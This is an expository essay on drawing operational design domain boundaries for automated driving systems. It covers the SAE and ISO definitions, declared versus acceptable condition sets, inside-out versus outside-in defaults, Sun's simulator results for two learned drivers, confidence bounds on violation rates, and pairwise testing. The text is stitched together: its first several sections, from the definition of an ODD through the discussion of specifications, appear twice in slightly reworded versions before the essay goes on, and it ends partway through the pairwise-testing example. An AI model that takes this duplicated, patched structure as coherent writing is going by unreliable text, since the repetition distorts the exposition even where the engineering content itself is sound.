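# Drawing the boundary of an operational design domain for automated driving: from tested conditions outward or from clustered failures inward

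## What is an operational design domain, and what can be wrong with its boundary?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions, such as road type, weather, light, traffic and speed, in which a driving automation system is meant to work. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE defines the ODD as the conditions in which a system, or a single feature of it, "is specifically designed to function", and gives as examples limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE never explains what an "operating condition" or a "restriction" is. This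 vagueness becomes a problem when somebody has to decide whether a wet road at dusk is inside the ODD.

At level 3 and above, an automated driving system (ADS), meaning the hardware and software together, performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. A level 5 system would have no limits on where it could drive. The ODD therefore matters most at levels 3 and 4, where the system drives alone but only in some conditions, and a person or a fallback manoeuvre has to take over when those conditions end.

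### Writing a domain down

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides a vocabulary for describing ODDs. Its basic unit is the attribute, a describable property of the operating conditions, and it groups attributes into three categories. Scenery elements are things that stay in one place, such as road types, lane markings, junctions and zones. A drawbridge counts as scenery even though it opens, because its location does not change. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, illumination and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The British standards body has since reissued its own older taxonomy as a guide to applying the ISO one (BSI, 2025).

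A real ODD can be short. Shakeri (2024), in *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains*, summarises the conditions for DRIVE PILOT, a level 3 motorway system from Mercedes-Benz, from a company document of 2023. Under ISO's three heads they come to roughly this:

| Head | Conditions for DRIVE PILOT |
|---|---|
| Scenery | German motorway, at least two lanes, visible lane markings, no tunnel, no construction site |
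| Environment | No heavy rain, snowstorm or heavy fog |
| Dynamic elements | Heavy traffic, own speed up to 60 km/h |

A summary like this gives no number for "heavy rain", and a boundary needs one. ISO asks for an objective measure for every attribute. If a system can cope only with light rain, the definition should specify light rain, which ISO's example puts below 2.5 mm an hour.

Attributes can also depend on one another. ISO describes a system with a top speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain, so separate limits on speed and rain cannot define its domain. A limit can also include a duration, such as allowing heavy rain for up to two minutes. ISO leaves the manufacturer to decide exactly where to draw the boundary.

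### The domain and the world

ASAM, an association that writes standards for automotive development and testing, warns against confusing the ODD with the operational domain (OD) in the concept paper for OpenODD, its language for writing ODDs. The ODD describes an intended capability of the system, while the OD is what the world is actually like, and in most cases the two will differ. ISO adds the current operational domain, the conditions around the vehicle at this moment, and the target operational domain, the conditions where somebody plans to deploy it. For example, a robotaxi operator may want to serve a city whose winters lie outside the car's ODD. ISO notes that the operator then needs extra measures against the risk.

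Shakeri's slides illustrate the relation with a simple example that has two attributes. Road type can be motorway, regional or rural, and time of day can be day or night, so the OD consists of six combinations. A car on a regional road in daylight is at the point (regional, day). If its ODD contains only the two motorway points, the car is outside the ODD, and if it got there while driving itself, it has made an ODD exit.

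The general form is the same. Let V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ be the possible values of n attributes. The operational domain is the set of all their combinations,

X = V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ,

and an ODD is a subset of X. Shakeri draws from this a complaint about terminology. The ISO scheme goes by the name of an ODD taxonomy, yet it classifies the properties of X, which are the same for every vehicle, while an ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever its engineers change the sensors or the design.

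ASAM wants this subset to have a sharp boundary, so that every situation falls either in or out, with doubtful cases forced to one side. But a single point in X, such as "motorway, moderate rain, dusk", covers an enormous number of drives that differ in other ways, such as how much spray the lorries throw up, and ASAM concedes that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. So a system usually fails at some rate at a given point, rather than always or never.

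### The declared domain and the acceptable set

Two subsets of X now need separate names. Let D be the declared ODD, the one in the manufacturer's document. Let A be the acceptable set, all the conditions in which the system really performs well enough, whether or not anyone has tested them there. "Well enough" needs an acceptance criterion, for instance a maximum rate ρ at which the system may violate its safety requirements. If r(x) is the true violation rate in conditions x, then

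A = { x in X : r(x) ≤ ρ }.

An MIT thesis, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems*, similarly treats conditions as dimensions of a "conditional hyperspace" and looks for the boundary around the conditions with an acceptable level of risk. It demonstrates the approach on a simple forward collision avoidance system.

Ideally D and A would coincide. The boundary is too ambitious to the extent that the manufacturer has included conditions where the system does not meet the criterion (D ∖ A), and too conservative to the extent that the manufacturer has excluded conditions the system could have handled (A ∖ D).

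One boundary can be both at once. Take an invented system and two attributes, rain and light, with twelve combinations (each such combination, tested as a unit, is a cell):

| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | rightly in | rightly in | rightly in |
| Light rain | rightly in | rightly in | **out, but acceptable** |
| Moderate rain | rightly in | **in, but not acceptable** | rightly out |
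| Heavy rain | rightly out | rightly out | rightly out |

Here D and A contain seven cells each, but the car drives itself through moderate rain at dusk, where it should not, and refuses light rain at night, where it could. The size of an ODD is therefore weak evidence of whether it is right, since even a narrow one can contain a cell where the car should not drive itself.

The two errors are not equally serious. In D ∖ A, the vehicle keeps driving with a violation rate above the limit, and neither the system nor its user has any indication of the problem, because the conditions are inside D. In A ∖ D, the loss is mostly one of service, but a needless exclusion also causes needless exits. When an exit is imminent, ISO says the system should ask the user to take over, bring the vehicle to a state of minimal risk, or switch to a degraded mode. Doing this at every drizzle after dark would put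 a heavy burden on the person who has to take the wheel, so shrinking D is not automatically safer.

How much either error matters also depends on how often the vehicle encounters the conditions. If P is the distribution of conditions over the intended driving, then P(D ∖ A) is the share of that driving that the ODD wrongly admits, and P(A ∖ D) is the share it wrongly excludes. A bad cell that occurs on one drive in ten thousand matters less than one that occurs every November evening, unless its consequences are much worse. ASAM lists exposure to particular attribute values among the quantities its format should let people measure.

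### A moving target

Which conditions belong to A depends on the limit ρ. Tightening ρ from one violation per thousand hours to one per hundred thousand may remove conditions from A but cannot add any. The same D, on the same car, may therefore be too conservative under the first limit and too ambitious under the second, so we can judge whether a boundary is right only against a stated criterion.

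*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) defines the operational design domain (ODD) for computing systems in general. It treats the ODD as a set of pairs, each made up of a context and the utility the system provides in that context, where every pair satisfies the design's requirements and constraints. One of its examples is a small network device designed to support ten packets per second with up to −30 dB of interference. The interference figure means little without the packet rate. Similarly, "works in moderate rain" means little without the vehicle's speed and the number of violations.

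A also changes with the system. Shakeri mentions sensors and design decisions, and the point matters more for a car that receives software updates, because each new version has its own violation rate r(x) in every condition. If an update retrains the perception model, the new A need not contain the old one. For example, the model may have got better at night and slightly worse in fog. The printed D does not change with the update, so its boundary can become too ambitious.

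*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) observes that domain experts have traditionally written ODDs by hand, early in development. No finished system exists at that stage, so D begins as a goal for the engineers and only later becomes a claim to compare with A. The paper proposes a mathematical procedure for deriving an ODD from data alone. ISO allows the developer to widen or narrow the attributes over several rounds as the work proceeds.

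### Why nobody can read the acceptable set off a specification

Sometimes an engineer can deduce part of the boundary at a desk, from a requirement and a known property of a component. Shakeri's slides start with a United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, which requires a vehicle travelling at 130 km/h to detect what is ahead of it at a distance of at least 150 metres. Sensor type and light both affect how far ahead a car can detect objects, so the slides derive the ODD statement that a system with only a camera shall not drive at up to 130 km/h at night.

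A learned component comes without a full specification of its limits. A camera's maker can measure and state its range in the dark, but no document states whether a neural network will recognise a cyclist in a rain cape, lit from behind, because nobody wrote the rule by which it recognises cyclists. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition from the standard ISO/PAS 8800, under which an AI model draws inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". They add that such models can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, which puts their inner workings beyond human inspection, and are so nonlinear that a slight change in the input can produce a large change in the output.

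The training data do not determine A either, and taken alone they are fairly weak evidence about it. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* points out that a trained network can give correct answers outside its training set. A network may also not learn to handle a condition that its training data contain.

Nolte and colleagues would resist putting all the blame on learning, and I think a reader should take their objection seriously.

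## What is an operational design domain, and what can be wrong with its boundary?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers design a driving automation system, including the kinds of road, weather, light, traffic and speed. The usual definition comes from J3016, the standard in which the engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE defines the ODD as the conditions in which a system, or a single feature of it, "is specifically designed to function", and gives as examples limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE never explains what an "operating condition" or a "restriction"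 is. This vagueness causes problems when somebody has to decide whether a wet road at dusk is inside the ODD.

An automated driving system (ADS, the hardware and software together) at level 3 or above performs the whole driving task while active. A level 5 system would have no limits on where it could drive. The ODD therefore matters most at levels 3 and 4, where the system drives alone but only in some conditions, and a person or a fallback manoeuvre has to take over when those conditions end.

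### Writing a domain down

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides a vocabulary for describing ODDs. Its basic unit is the attribute, one describable property of the operating conditions, and it groups attributes into three categories. Scenery elements are those that stay in one place, such as road types, lane markings, junctions and zones. A drawbridge counts as scenery even though it opens, because its location does not change. Environmental conditions include weather, particulates, illumination and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The British standards body, BSI (2025), has since reissued its own older taxonomy, on which ISO had drawn, as a guide to applying the ISO standard.

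A real ODD can be short. Shakeri (2024), in *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains*, summarises the conditions for DRIVE PILOT, a level 3 motorway system from Mercedes-Benz, and points to a company document of 2023. Under ISO's three heads they come to roughly this:

| Head | Conditions for DRIVE PILOT |
|---|---|
| Scenery | German motorway, at least two lanes, visible lane markings, no tunnel, no construction site |
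| Environment | No heavy rain, snowstorm or heavy fog |
| Dynamic elements | Heavy traffic, own speed up to 60 km/h |

A summary like this gives no number for "heavy rain", but a boundary needs one. ISO asks for an objective measure for every attribute. If a system can cope only with light rain, the definition should be detailed enough to specify that limit. ISO's example puts light rain below 2.5 mm an hour.

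Attributes can also depend on one another. ISO describes a system whose top speed is 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain, so the speed limit depends on the weather. A domain can also limit how long a condition lasts, for example by allowing heavy rain for up to two minutes. ISO leaves it to the manufacturer to set the exact boundary.

### The domain and the world

In its concept paper for OpenODD, a language for writing ODDs, ASAM, an association that writes standards for automotive development and testing, warns against confusing the ODD with the operational domain (OD). The ODD describes an intended capability of the system, while the OD is the actual conditions in the world, and the two differ in most cases. ISO adds the current operational domain, the conditions around the vehicle at this moment, and the target operational domain, the conditions where someone plans to deploy it. If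 a robotaxi operator wants to serve a city whose winters lie outside the car's ODD, ISO says the system needs extra measures against the risk.

Shakeri's slides illustrate the relation with a toy world of two attributes. Road type can be motorway, regional or rural, and time of day can be day or night, so the OD consists of six points. A car on a regional road in daylight is at the point (regional, day). If its ODD contains only the two motorway points, the car is outside its ODD, and if it got there while driving itself, it has made an ODD exit.

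The general form is the same. Let V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ be the sets of possible values of n attributes. The operational domain is the set of all their combinations,

X = V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ,

and an ODD is a subset of X. Shakeri draws from this a complaint about terminology. The ISO scheme goes by the name of an ODD taxonomy, yet it classifies the properties of X, which exist whatever vehicle is driving, while an ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever its engineers change the sensors or the design.

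ASAM wants a sharp boundary for this subset, so that every situation, even a doubtful one, falls either inside or outside it. But a single point in X, such as "motorway, moderate rain, dusk", covers an enormous number of different drives, with different lorries throwing up different amounts of spray, and ASAM concedes that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. So a system usually fails at some rate at a given point, rather than always or never.

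### The declared domain and the acceptable set

Two subsets of X now need separate names. Let D be the declared ODD, the one in the manufacturer's document. Let A be the acceptable set, all the conditions in which the system really performs well enough, whether or not anyone has tested it there. "Well enough" needs an acceptance criterion, for instance a maximum rate ρ at which the system may violate its safety requirements. If r(x) is the true violation rate in conditions x, then

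A = { x in X : r(x) ≤ ρ }.

An MIT thesis, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems*, similarly treats the relevant conditions as dimensions of a "conditional hyperspace" and looks for the boundary around those with acceptable risk. It demonstrates the approach on a simple forward collision avoidance system.

Ideally D and A would coincide, but they can differ in two ways. The boundary is too ambitious to the extent that the manufacturer has admitted conditions in which the system does not meet the criterion. These are the conditions in D but not in A, written D ∖ A. The boundary is too conservative to the extent that it excludes conditions the system could have handled. These are the conditions in A but not in D, written A ∖ D.

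One boundary can be both at once. Take an invented system and two attributes, rain and light, with twelve combinations, or cells:

| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | rightly in | rightly in | rightly in |
| Light rain | rightly in | rightly in | **out, but acceptable** |
| Moderate rain | rightly in | **in, but not acceptable** | rightly out |
| Heavy rain | rightly out | rightly out | rightly out |

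Here D and A each contain seven cells, but not the same seven. The car drives itself through moderate rain at dusk, where it should not, and does not drive itself in light rain at night, where it could. Comparing only the sizes of D and A would miss both errors, so knowing that an ODD is "narrow" or "wide" doesn't tell us much about whether it is right.

The two errors are not equally serious. In D ∖ A, the vehicle keeps driving with a violation rate above the limit, and the user has no reason to suspect it because the vehicle is still inside D. In A ∖ D, the user mostly loses service, but needless exclusions also cause needless exits. When an exit is imminent, ISO calls for the system to ask the user to take over, bring the vehicle to a state of minimal risk, or switch to a degraded mode. If this happens every time it drizzles after dark, it places heavy demands on the user who has to take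 over, so shrinking D is not automatically safer.

How much either error matters also depends on how often the vehicle meets the conditions involved. If P is the distribution of conditions over the intended driving, then P(D ∖ A) is the share of that driving that the ODD wrongly includes, and P(A ∖ D) is the share it wrongly excludes. A bad cell that occurs on one drive in ten thousand matters less than one that occurs every November evening, unless its consequences are much worse. ASAM lists exposure to particular attribute values among the quantities its format should let people measure.

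### A moving target

A depends on the limit ρ as well as on the driving conditions. Tightening ρ from one violation per thousand hours to one per hundred thousand can remove conditions from A but cannot add any. The same D, on the same car, may therefore be too conservative under the first limit and too ambitious under the second, so we can judge whether a boundary is right only against a stated criterion.

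*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) includes this dependence in its definition of the ODD. For computing systems in general, it defines the ODD as a set of pairs, each consisting of a context and the utility the system provides in that context, where every pair satisfies the design's requirements and constraints. In one of its examples, a small networked system is designed to support ten packets per second for up to −30 dB of interference. The interference figure means little without the packet rate, just as "works in moderate rain" means little without the speed and the number of violations.

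A also changes with the system. Shakeri discusses this in terms of sensors and design decisions, and it matters more for a car that receives software updates, because each new version has its own violation rate r(x) in every condition. If an update retrains the perception model, the new A need not contain the old one. For example, the model may have got better at night and slightly worse in fog. The document still states the old D, so its boundary can become too ambitious without anyone changing it.

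*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) observes that domain experts have traditionally written ODDs by hand, early in development. No finished system exists at that stage, so D is at first a goal for the engineers and only later a claim that can be compared with A. The paper instead proposes a mathematical procedure for deriving an ODD from data alone. ISO allows the developer to widen or narrow the attributes over several rounds of development.

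### Why nobody can read the acceptable set off a specification

Sometimes an engineer can deduce part of the boundary at a desk, from a requirement and a known property of a component. Shakeri's slides give an example that starts from a United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, which requires a vehicle travelling at 130 km/h to detect what is ahead of it at a distance of at least 150 metres. Sensor type and light both affect how far a car can detect objects. From these, Shakeri derives the ODD statement that a system with only a camera shall not drive at up to 130 km/h at night.

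A camera's maker can measure and state its range in the dark. But no document states whether a neural network will recognise a cyclist in a rain cape with headlights behind him, because nobody wrote the rule by which it recognises cyclists. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition from the standard ISO/PAS 8800, under which an AI model draws inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". The paper adds that such models can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, too many for people to inspect their inner workings, and that they are highly nonlinear, so a slight change in the input can produce a large change in the output.

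The training data do not determine what A contains either. A trained network can make predictions outside its training set, as *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* points out, and some of them will be good. The network may also not have learned to handle every condition in the data.

Nolte and colleagues have a point when they decline to put all the blame on learning. Even a driving program made entirely of explicit rules would meet situations that its developers had not foreseen, and its A would not follow from its source code alone. Learning takes away only some of the grounds engineers had for expecting a system to be safe before they tested it. They used to inspect the system's parts, which gave them good reason to expect that it was safe, and the tests then confirmed or refuted that expectation. When part of the system is a black box, they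 have less reason to expect safety beforehand and must rely more on the tests.

### Two defaults for conditions nobody has examined

Tests or real driving records will leave most of X uncovered. The grid above had only twelve cells, but ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, and ISO's scheme has many more than ten attributes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) rules out enumerating every conceivable driving situation and instead calls for test cases that cover the essential scenarios of the original design. A boundary with only an inside and an outside still has to place the uncovered combinations on one side or the other, even when we don't know where they belong.

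Call the widest domain under consideration W, and divide it into G, the conditions that examination has shown to be acceptable, B, those it has shown to be bad, and U, those nobody has examined. There are two simple ways to draw D:

- Inside-out: D = G. A condition stays out until evidence brings it in.
- Outside-in: D = W ∖ B, which is G and U together. A condition stays in until failures remove it.

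Given the same test results, the two boundaries differ by exactly U. The whole disagreement concerns conditions for which there are no results.

If every verdict in G and B is correct, which a finite number of tests can seldom guarantee, the inside-out boundary can only be too conservative, by excluding acceptable conditions in U, and the outside-in boundary can only be too ambitious within W, by admitting bad conditions in U. Suppose, for example, that W has 1,000 cells and a team has examined 300 of them, finding 270 acceptable and 30 bad. Inside-out admits 270 cells and outside-in admits 970. If one in ten of the other 700 cells is also bad, inside-out excludes 630 acceptable cells and outside-in admits 70 bad ones. The actual share of bad cells among those 700 depends on which conditions the team tested first. It will be lower than one in ten if the team started with the conditions most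 likely to cause trouble, and higher if it started with easy ones such as dry roads at noon.

In practice, people don't apply either rule quite this strictly. Those who build outward want to make some claim about the gaps between tested cells, and cutting inward usually removes more than the exact conditions that failed.

"Inside-out" and "outside-in" are plain descriptions. The nearest established terms are ASAM's "restrictive" and "permissive" modes, which determine how to read an ODD document that leaves something unspecified. In restrictive mode, anything unspecified is outside the ODD, while in permissive mode it is inside. A blank ODD therefore allows nothing in restrictive mode and everything on the list of attributes in permissive mode. ASAM's concept paper shows how the permissive reading can go wrong. If an ODD doesn't mention lane width, it declares that the car can handle a lane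 1.5 metres wide, which an ordinary car is unlikely to do. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the scheme to farm machines, notes that the mode can be set for the whole domain or for single attributes. ASAM (2025) has since released OpenODD version 1.0.0.

The mode closely resembles the choice between inside-out and outside-in, but it governs how a reader interprets conditions the text leaves unspecified, whereas the default for unexamined conditions governs how evidence gets into the text. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), which supports only restrictive definitions for now, notes that default values and templates can reproduce the effect of removing elements from a complete set. The same D can therefore be written in either form. A team might find its boundary by cutting away failures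 and then publish the result as a restrictive list, and a reader who saw only the list could easily mistake it for a record of what the team had tested.

ISO's format has statements of inclusion, exclusion and condition, and two of its rules are fairly permissive. If a developer names a zone, the ODD includes everything inside it that the developer doesn't expressly exclude. Naming a broad attribute also includes all of its predefined subattributes, whether or not the developer mentions them. So a team that has tested half the streets in a district, but names the whole district without exclusions, has included the untested streets in its ODD.

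## How is a boundary built outward from tested conditions?

The inside-out method starts with an empty ODD and adds conditions as the system passes tests in them. Engineers choose the attributes they expect to matter and divide each into a few values or bands, which gives a grid of cells. They set an acceptance criterion, run the system many times in every cell, and compare the results with the criterion. They add each cell that passes to the ODD, leave out those that fail, and retrain the system on the failed conditions before the next round.

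Sun's (2022) doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, applied this procedure to two learned drivers in a simulator. Both drivers are now dated, but the thesis is still useful because it gives the results for every cell, so a reader can redo each admission decision by hand.

### Choosing the cells

Sun sorts attributes into six layers: the geometry of the road, fixed infrastructure such as barriers and traffic lights, temporary changes such as cones, moving traffic, weather, and the availability of maps and other data. The first three stay the same along a given route, so a tester can hold them fixed and vary the rest. Sun recommends moving through the layers one after another to limit the number of combinations.

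The experiment varied only lighting and weather. The lighting was set to noon (the sun 60° above the horizon), sunset (half a degree above it) or night. The weather was cloudy, rainy or foggy, and Sun divided each type into light, medium and heavy by cutting the simulator's scale of 0 to 100 at 30 and 70. This gave 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells.

This grid has no cell for rain and fog together, although they often occur together on a November evening. Treating cloud, rain and fog as separate attributes with three levels each, alongside the three light values, would have produced 81 cells. Each light value is a single position of the sun, so there are no results for a low afternoon sun. Including that condition in the domain would require an assumption about conditions between the tested ones.

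### The drivers, the tasks and the limit

Both drivers learned by imitating recorded driving in two towns of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The recordings covered clear noon, clear sunset and wet noon, but not night or fog. CIL (conditional imitation learning) takes a camera image and a command such as "left" and directly produces a driving action. CAL (conditional affordance learning) estimates a few quantities from the image, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and the car's offset from the lane centre, and passes them to a conventional controller.

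Sun tested them in a third town on two tasks, following a single-lane road and turning at a T-junction. Each run had a random number of other vehicles and pedestrians, between 20 and 80 of each on the map. Sun did 100 runs for each combination of cell, task and driver, for a total of 10,800.

The safety requirements are formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities must behave over time. Both drivers had to satisfy

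always d < w/2,

where d is the distance from the lane centre and w is the lane width. CAL also had to keep the summed error of its distance estimate under 3 metres over five consecutive frames. CIL makes no such estimate, so Sun could not test it on this. To enter the ODD, a cell needed a violation rate below 5% and, for CAL, a mean absolute error below 0.2 m in the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead.

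### What the two drivers were left with

CIL ended with an empty ODD. Its best cell was lane following in light rain at noon, with 6% violations, and it never got below 10% when turning. CAL did much better, although it had more requirements to meet. These are its lane-following results, with the violation rate first and the mean distance error second, and the admitted cells in bold:

| | Noon | Sunset | Night |
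|---|---|---|---|
| Light cloud | **0%, 0.14 m** | **0%, 0.14 m** | 1%, 0.24 m |
| Medium cloud | **0%, 0.15 m** | **0%, 0.14 m** | 6%, 0.26 m |
| Heavy cloud | **0%, 0.15 m** | **1%, 0.16 m** | 9%, 0.28 m |
| Light rain | **0%, 0.14 m** | **0%, 0.14 m** | 3%, 0.24 m |
| Medium rain | **1%, 0.16 m** | **3%, 0.18 m** | 12%, 0.30 m |
| Heavy rain | 5%, 0.22 m | 9%, 0.21 m | 30%, 0.53 m |
| Light fog | **0%, 0.14 m** | **0%, 0.16 m** | 8%, 0.25 m |
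| Medium fog | 9%, 0.19 m | 9%, 0.24 m | 20%, 0.58 m |
| Heavy fog | 9%, 0.80 m | 18%, 0.87 m | 31%, 0.81 m |

The twelve bold cells are exactly those in Sun's published ODD for lane following. For turning, the published ODD has nine cells: all three degrees of cloud at noon and at sunset, light and medium rain at noon, and light rain at sunset.

The turning list seems to be missing one cell. In light fog at sunset, CAL had 1% violations and a mean error of 0.17 m, which satisfies both limits. Sun leaves this cell out without giving a reason, so the boundary is one cell too conservative by the thesis's own criterion. The omission may be a slip, or it may be deliberate caution, since light fog at noon just misses the error limit at 0.2 m in the table and it would look odd to admit fog at sunset but not at noon.

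The choice of criterion also explains why night is excluded entirely. On violations alone, CAL would have kept light cloud and light rain at night in both tasks, with rates from 1% to 4%, and only the 0.2 m limit on mean error excludes them. Sun remarks that this error correlates only weakly with how well the car drives, so the evidence for excluding those four results is weaker than it appears in the table. The criterion did not include route completion. The cell for lane following in medium rain at sunset is still in the ODD, although one run in a hundred ended in a collision or ran out of time.

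### What a hundred runs can show

The violation rate in a table is an estimate of the true rate r(x), on which the acceptable set depends. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) makes this point about automated driving in general, attaching a confidence interval to every measured rate and using a statistical test to compare it with the acceptable rate.

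The same can be done for CAL, on the assumption that each percentage is a number of runs out of 100. (Sun's table calls the figure an average violation, which could also mean a share of driving time.) Suppose k of n independent runs contain a violation. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate u at which k or fewer violations would occur only 5% of the time:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

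With no violations this reduces to u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 runs the bounds are:

| Violations in 100 runs | Upper bound on the true rate | Shown to be under 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | yes |
| 1 | 4.7% | yes |
| 2 | 6.2% | no |
| 3 | 7.6% | no |
| 4 | 8.9% | no |

Of CAL's 21 admitted cells across the two tasks, 20 had at most one violation. The exception, lane following in medium rain at sunset, had a violation rate of 3%. Its true rate could well be 7%, so the experiment does not show that it belongs in the ODD. There is better evidence for including the foggy sunset cell that Sun left out, which had one violation.

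A rule that admits any cell with a measured violation rate below 5% is lenient. A cell whose true rate is 6% has a 28% chance of producing four or fewer violations in 100 runs and being admitted. Allowing at most one violation lowers that chance to about 1.5%, but then an acceptable cell with a true rate of 2% is excluded about 60% of the time. With only 100 runs per cell, a team has to accept one of these errors.

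More runs reduce both. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives a standard formula for the number needed. Written with r for the true rate and ρ for the limit, it is

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(r(1−r)) + z₁₋β √(ρ(1−ρ)))² / (r − ρ)²,

where α is the risk of rejecting a good cell, β is the risk of admitting a bad one, and the z values come from the normal distribution. For a limit of 5%, a true rate of 2.5% and both risks at 5%, the answer is about 606 runs in each cell.

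The same reasoning applies to the cells that failed. CIL's best cell had six violations in 100 runs, and a driver with a true rate of exactly 5% would have six or more 38% of the time. So the experiment does not show that CIL's true rate in this cell is above 5%, but the inside-out method excludes the cell anyway.

A limit of 5% is suitable for a demonstration but too high for a car on the road. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* uses an acceptable rate of one in ten million tests for the most severe outcomes in a common situation, based on British figures for fatal crashes. Demonstrating that rate by counting would take about 30 million runs in every cell without one such outcome. Cell-by-cell testing can therefore establish limits on frequent, milder events such as leaving the lane, but a team has to argue separately that these events predict crashes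 well.

Some proposals require much less. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) treats a scenario space as covered when each unit of it has at least one safe test result. This is a reasonable definition of coverage but a poor rule for admitting a unit to the domain. One safe run gives an upper bound of 95% on the violation rate, and CAL would have passed such a test in medium rain at night 88 times out of 100. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) instead calculates how many test cases a vehicle must pass, without a failure, to reach a chosen level of confidence. The calculation treats a passed case as evidence about neighbouring cases, so the confidence is justified only to the extent that this assumption holds.

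### How large a cell can be

All these bounds describe the average over whatever runs the tester put into the cell. If a cell mixes easy and hard conditions, the average can pass while the hard part fails. Based on CAL's results, if Sun had made "sunset" a single cell and spread the runs evenly over the nine kinds of weather, the pooled rate of lane-following violations would have been 4.4%, which is under the limit. Heavy fog at sunset would then have passed on violations despite a rate of 18%.

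*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* therefore recommends dividing cells until all samples from one cell are likely to have the same failure rate, though it says this is hardly possible in practice. It also recommends that test cases occur in proportion to their frequency in real use. For an ODD boundary, I would apply that advice within cells rather than across them, because a rare cell must meet the criterion to be admitted, however little it contributes to the average. Within a cell such as "medium rain at sunset", the mix of traffic, road surfaces and spray should resemble what the car will encounter. Choosing a random number of cars between 20 and 80 only roughly approximates that mix.

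### When two mild conditions combine

Testing each attribute separately would require far fewer tests than testing every cell, but it would have given the wrong answer for CAL. In lane following, light cloud at noon produced no violations, while medium rain at noon and light cloud at night each produced a violation rate of 1%. If the effects of rain and darkness simply added up, the rate for medium rain at night would be about 2%, but the measured rate was 12%.

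This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the turning task gave nearly the same pattern, with 1%, 1% and 10%. Similarly, light fog caused no lane-following violations at noon but a violation rate of 8% at night.

A second difficulty can also make the first one less harmful. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, found several such interactions in a test of learned drivers. One driver, trained on rural roads on dry summer days, completed 92.1% of its runs on rural roads at night, 60.6% in a city by day, and 84.8% in a city at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may bring back some of the edges the driver relies on. An engineer who ranked conditions by apparent difficulty and tested only the hardest would have missed the daytime city streets, where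 the driver did worst.

### The price of a full grid

Developers test whole cells because attributes can interact, but a full grid soon requires too many runs. Ten attributes with three levels each make 59,049 cells. At 100 runs per cell, that is 5.9 million runs, or about eleven years of simulation on one machine if each run takes a minute. A thousand machines could finish in four days, and Sun considers parallel simulation a workable way to handle the volume. But twenty such attributes make about 3.5 billion cells, and a developer is unlikely to own enough machines to run each one 100 times.

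Testing on real vehicles is far more limited. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tested a learned driver on an actual car with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, glare, wet roads and heavy cloud. The study took more than 48 hours of driving over several months, and the final comparison had three runs for each condition. Three runs without a failure would leave an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate per run. So few runs can reveal a serious weakness but are not enough to justify admitting a cell under any strict criterion.

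### Testing pairs instead of cells

Combinatorial testing covers interactions between attributes without running the full grid. The tester covers every combination of values for any two attributes (pairwise testing), or for any t attributes (t-way testing). A set of tests that does this is called a covering array. Ten attributes with three levels each have 405 pairs of values, and about fifteen well-chosen tests can include them all. Higher-order coverage needs more tests. At three levels, three-way coverage needs at least 27 and six-way coverage at least 729, which is still far below the 59,049 in the full grid.

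Sun's grid is small enough to show the method. Treat light, kind of weather and degree as three attributes. Then nine cells are enough for pairwise coverage:

| | Cloud | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | light | medium | heavy |
| Sunset | medium | heavy | light |
| Night | heavy | light | medium |

The array pairs every time of day with every kind of weather and every degree, and every kind of weather with every degree. CAL's lane-following violations are above 5% in four of these nine cells, so the array would quickly have shown that fog, heavy rain and darkness cause trouble. But it doesn't include medium rain at night. The pairs "medium rain", "rain at night" and "medium weather at night" each appear in a different test.

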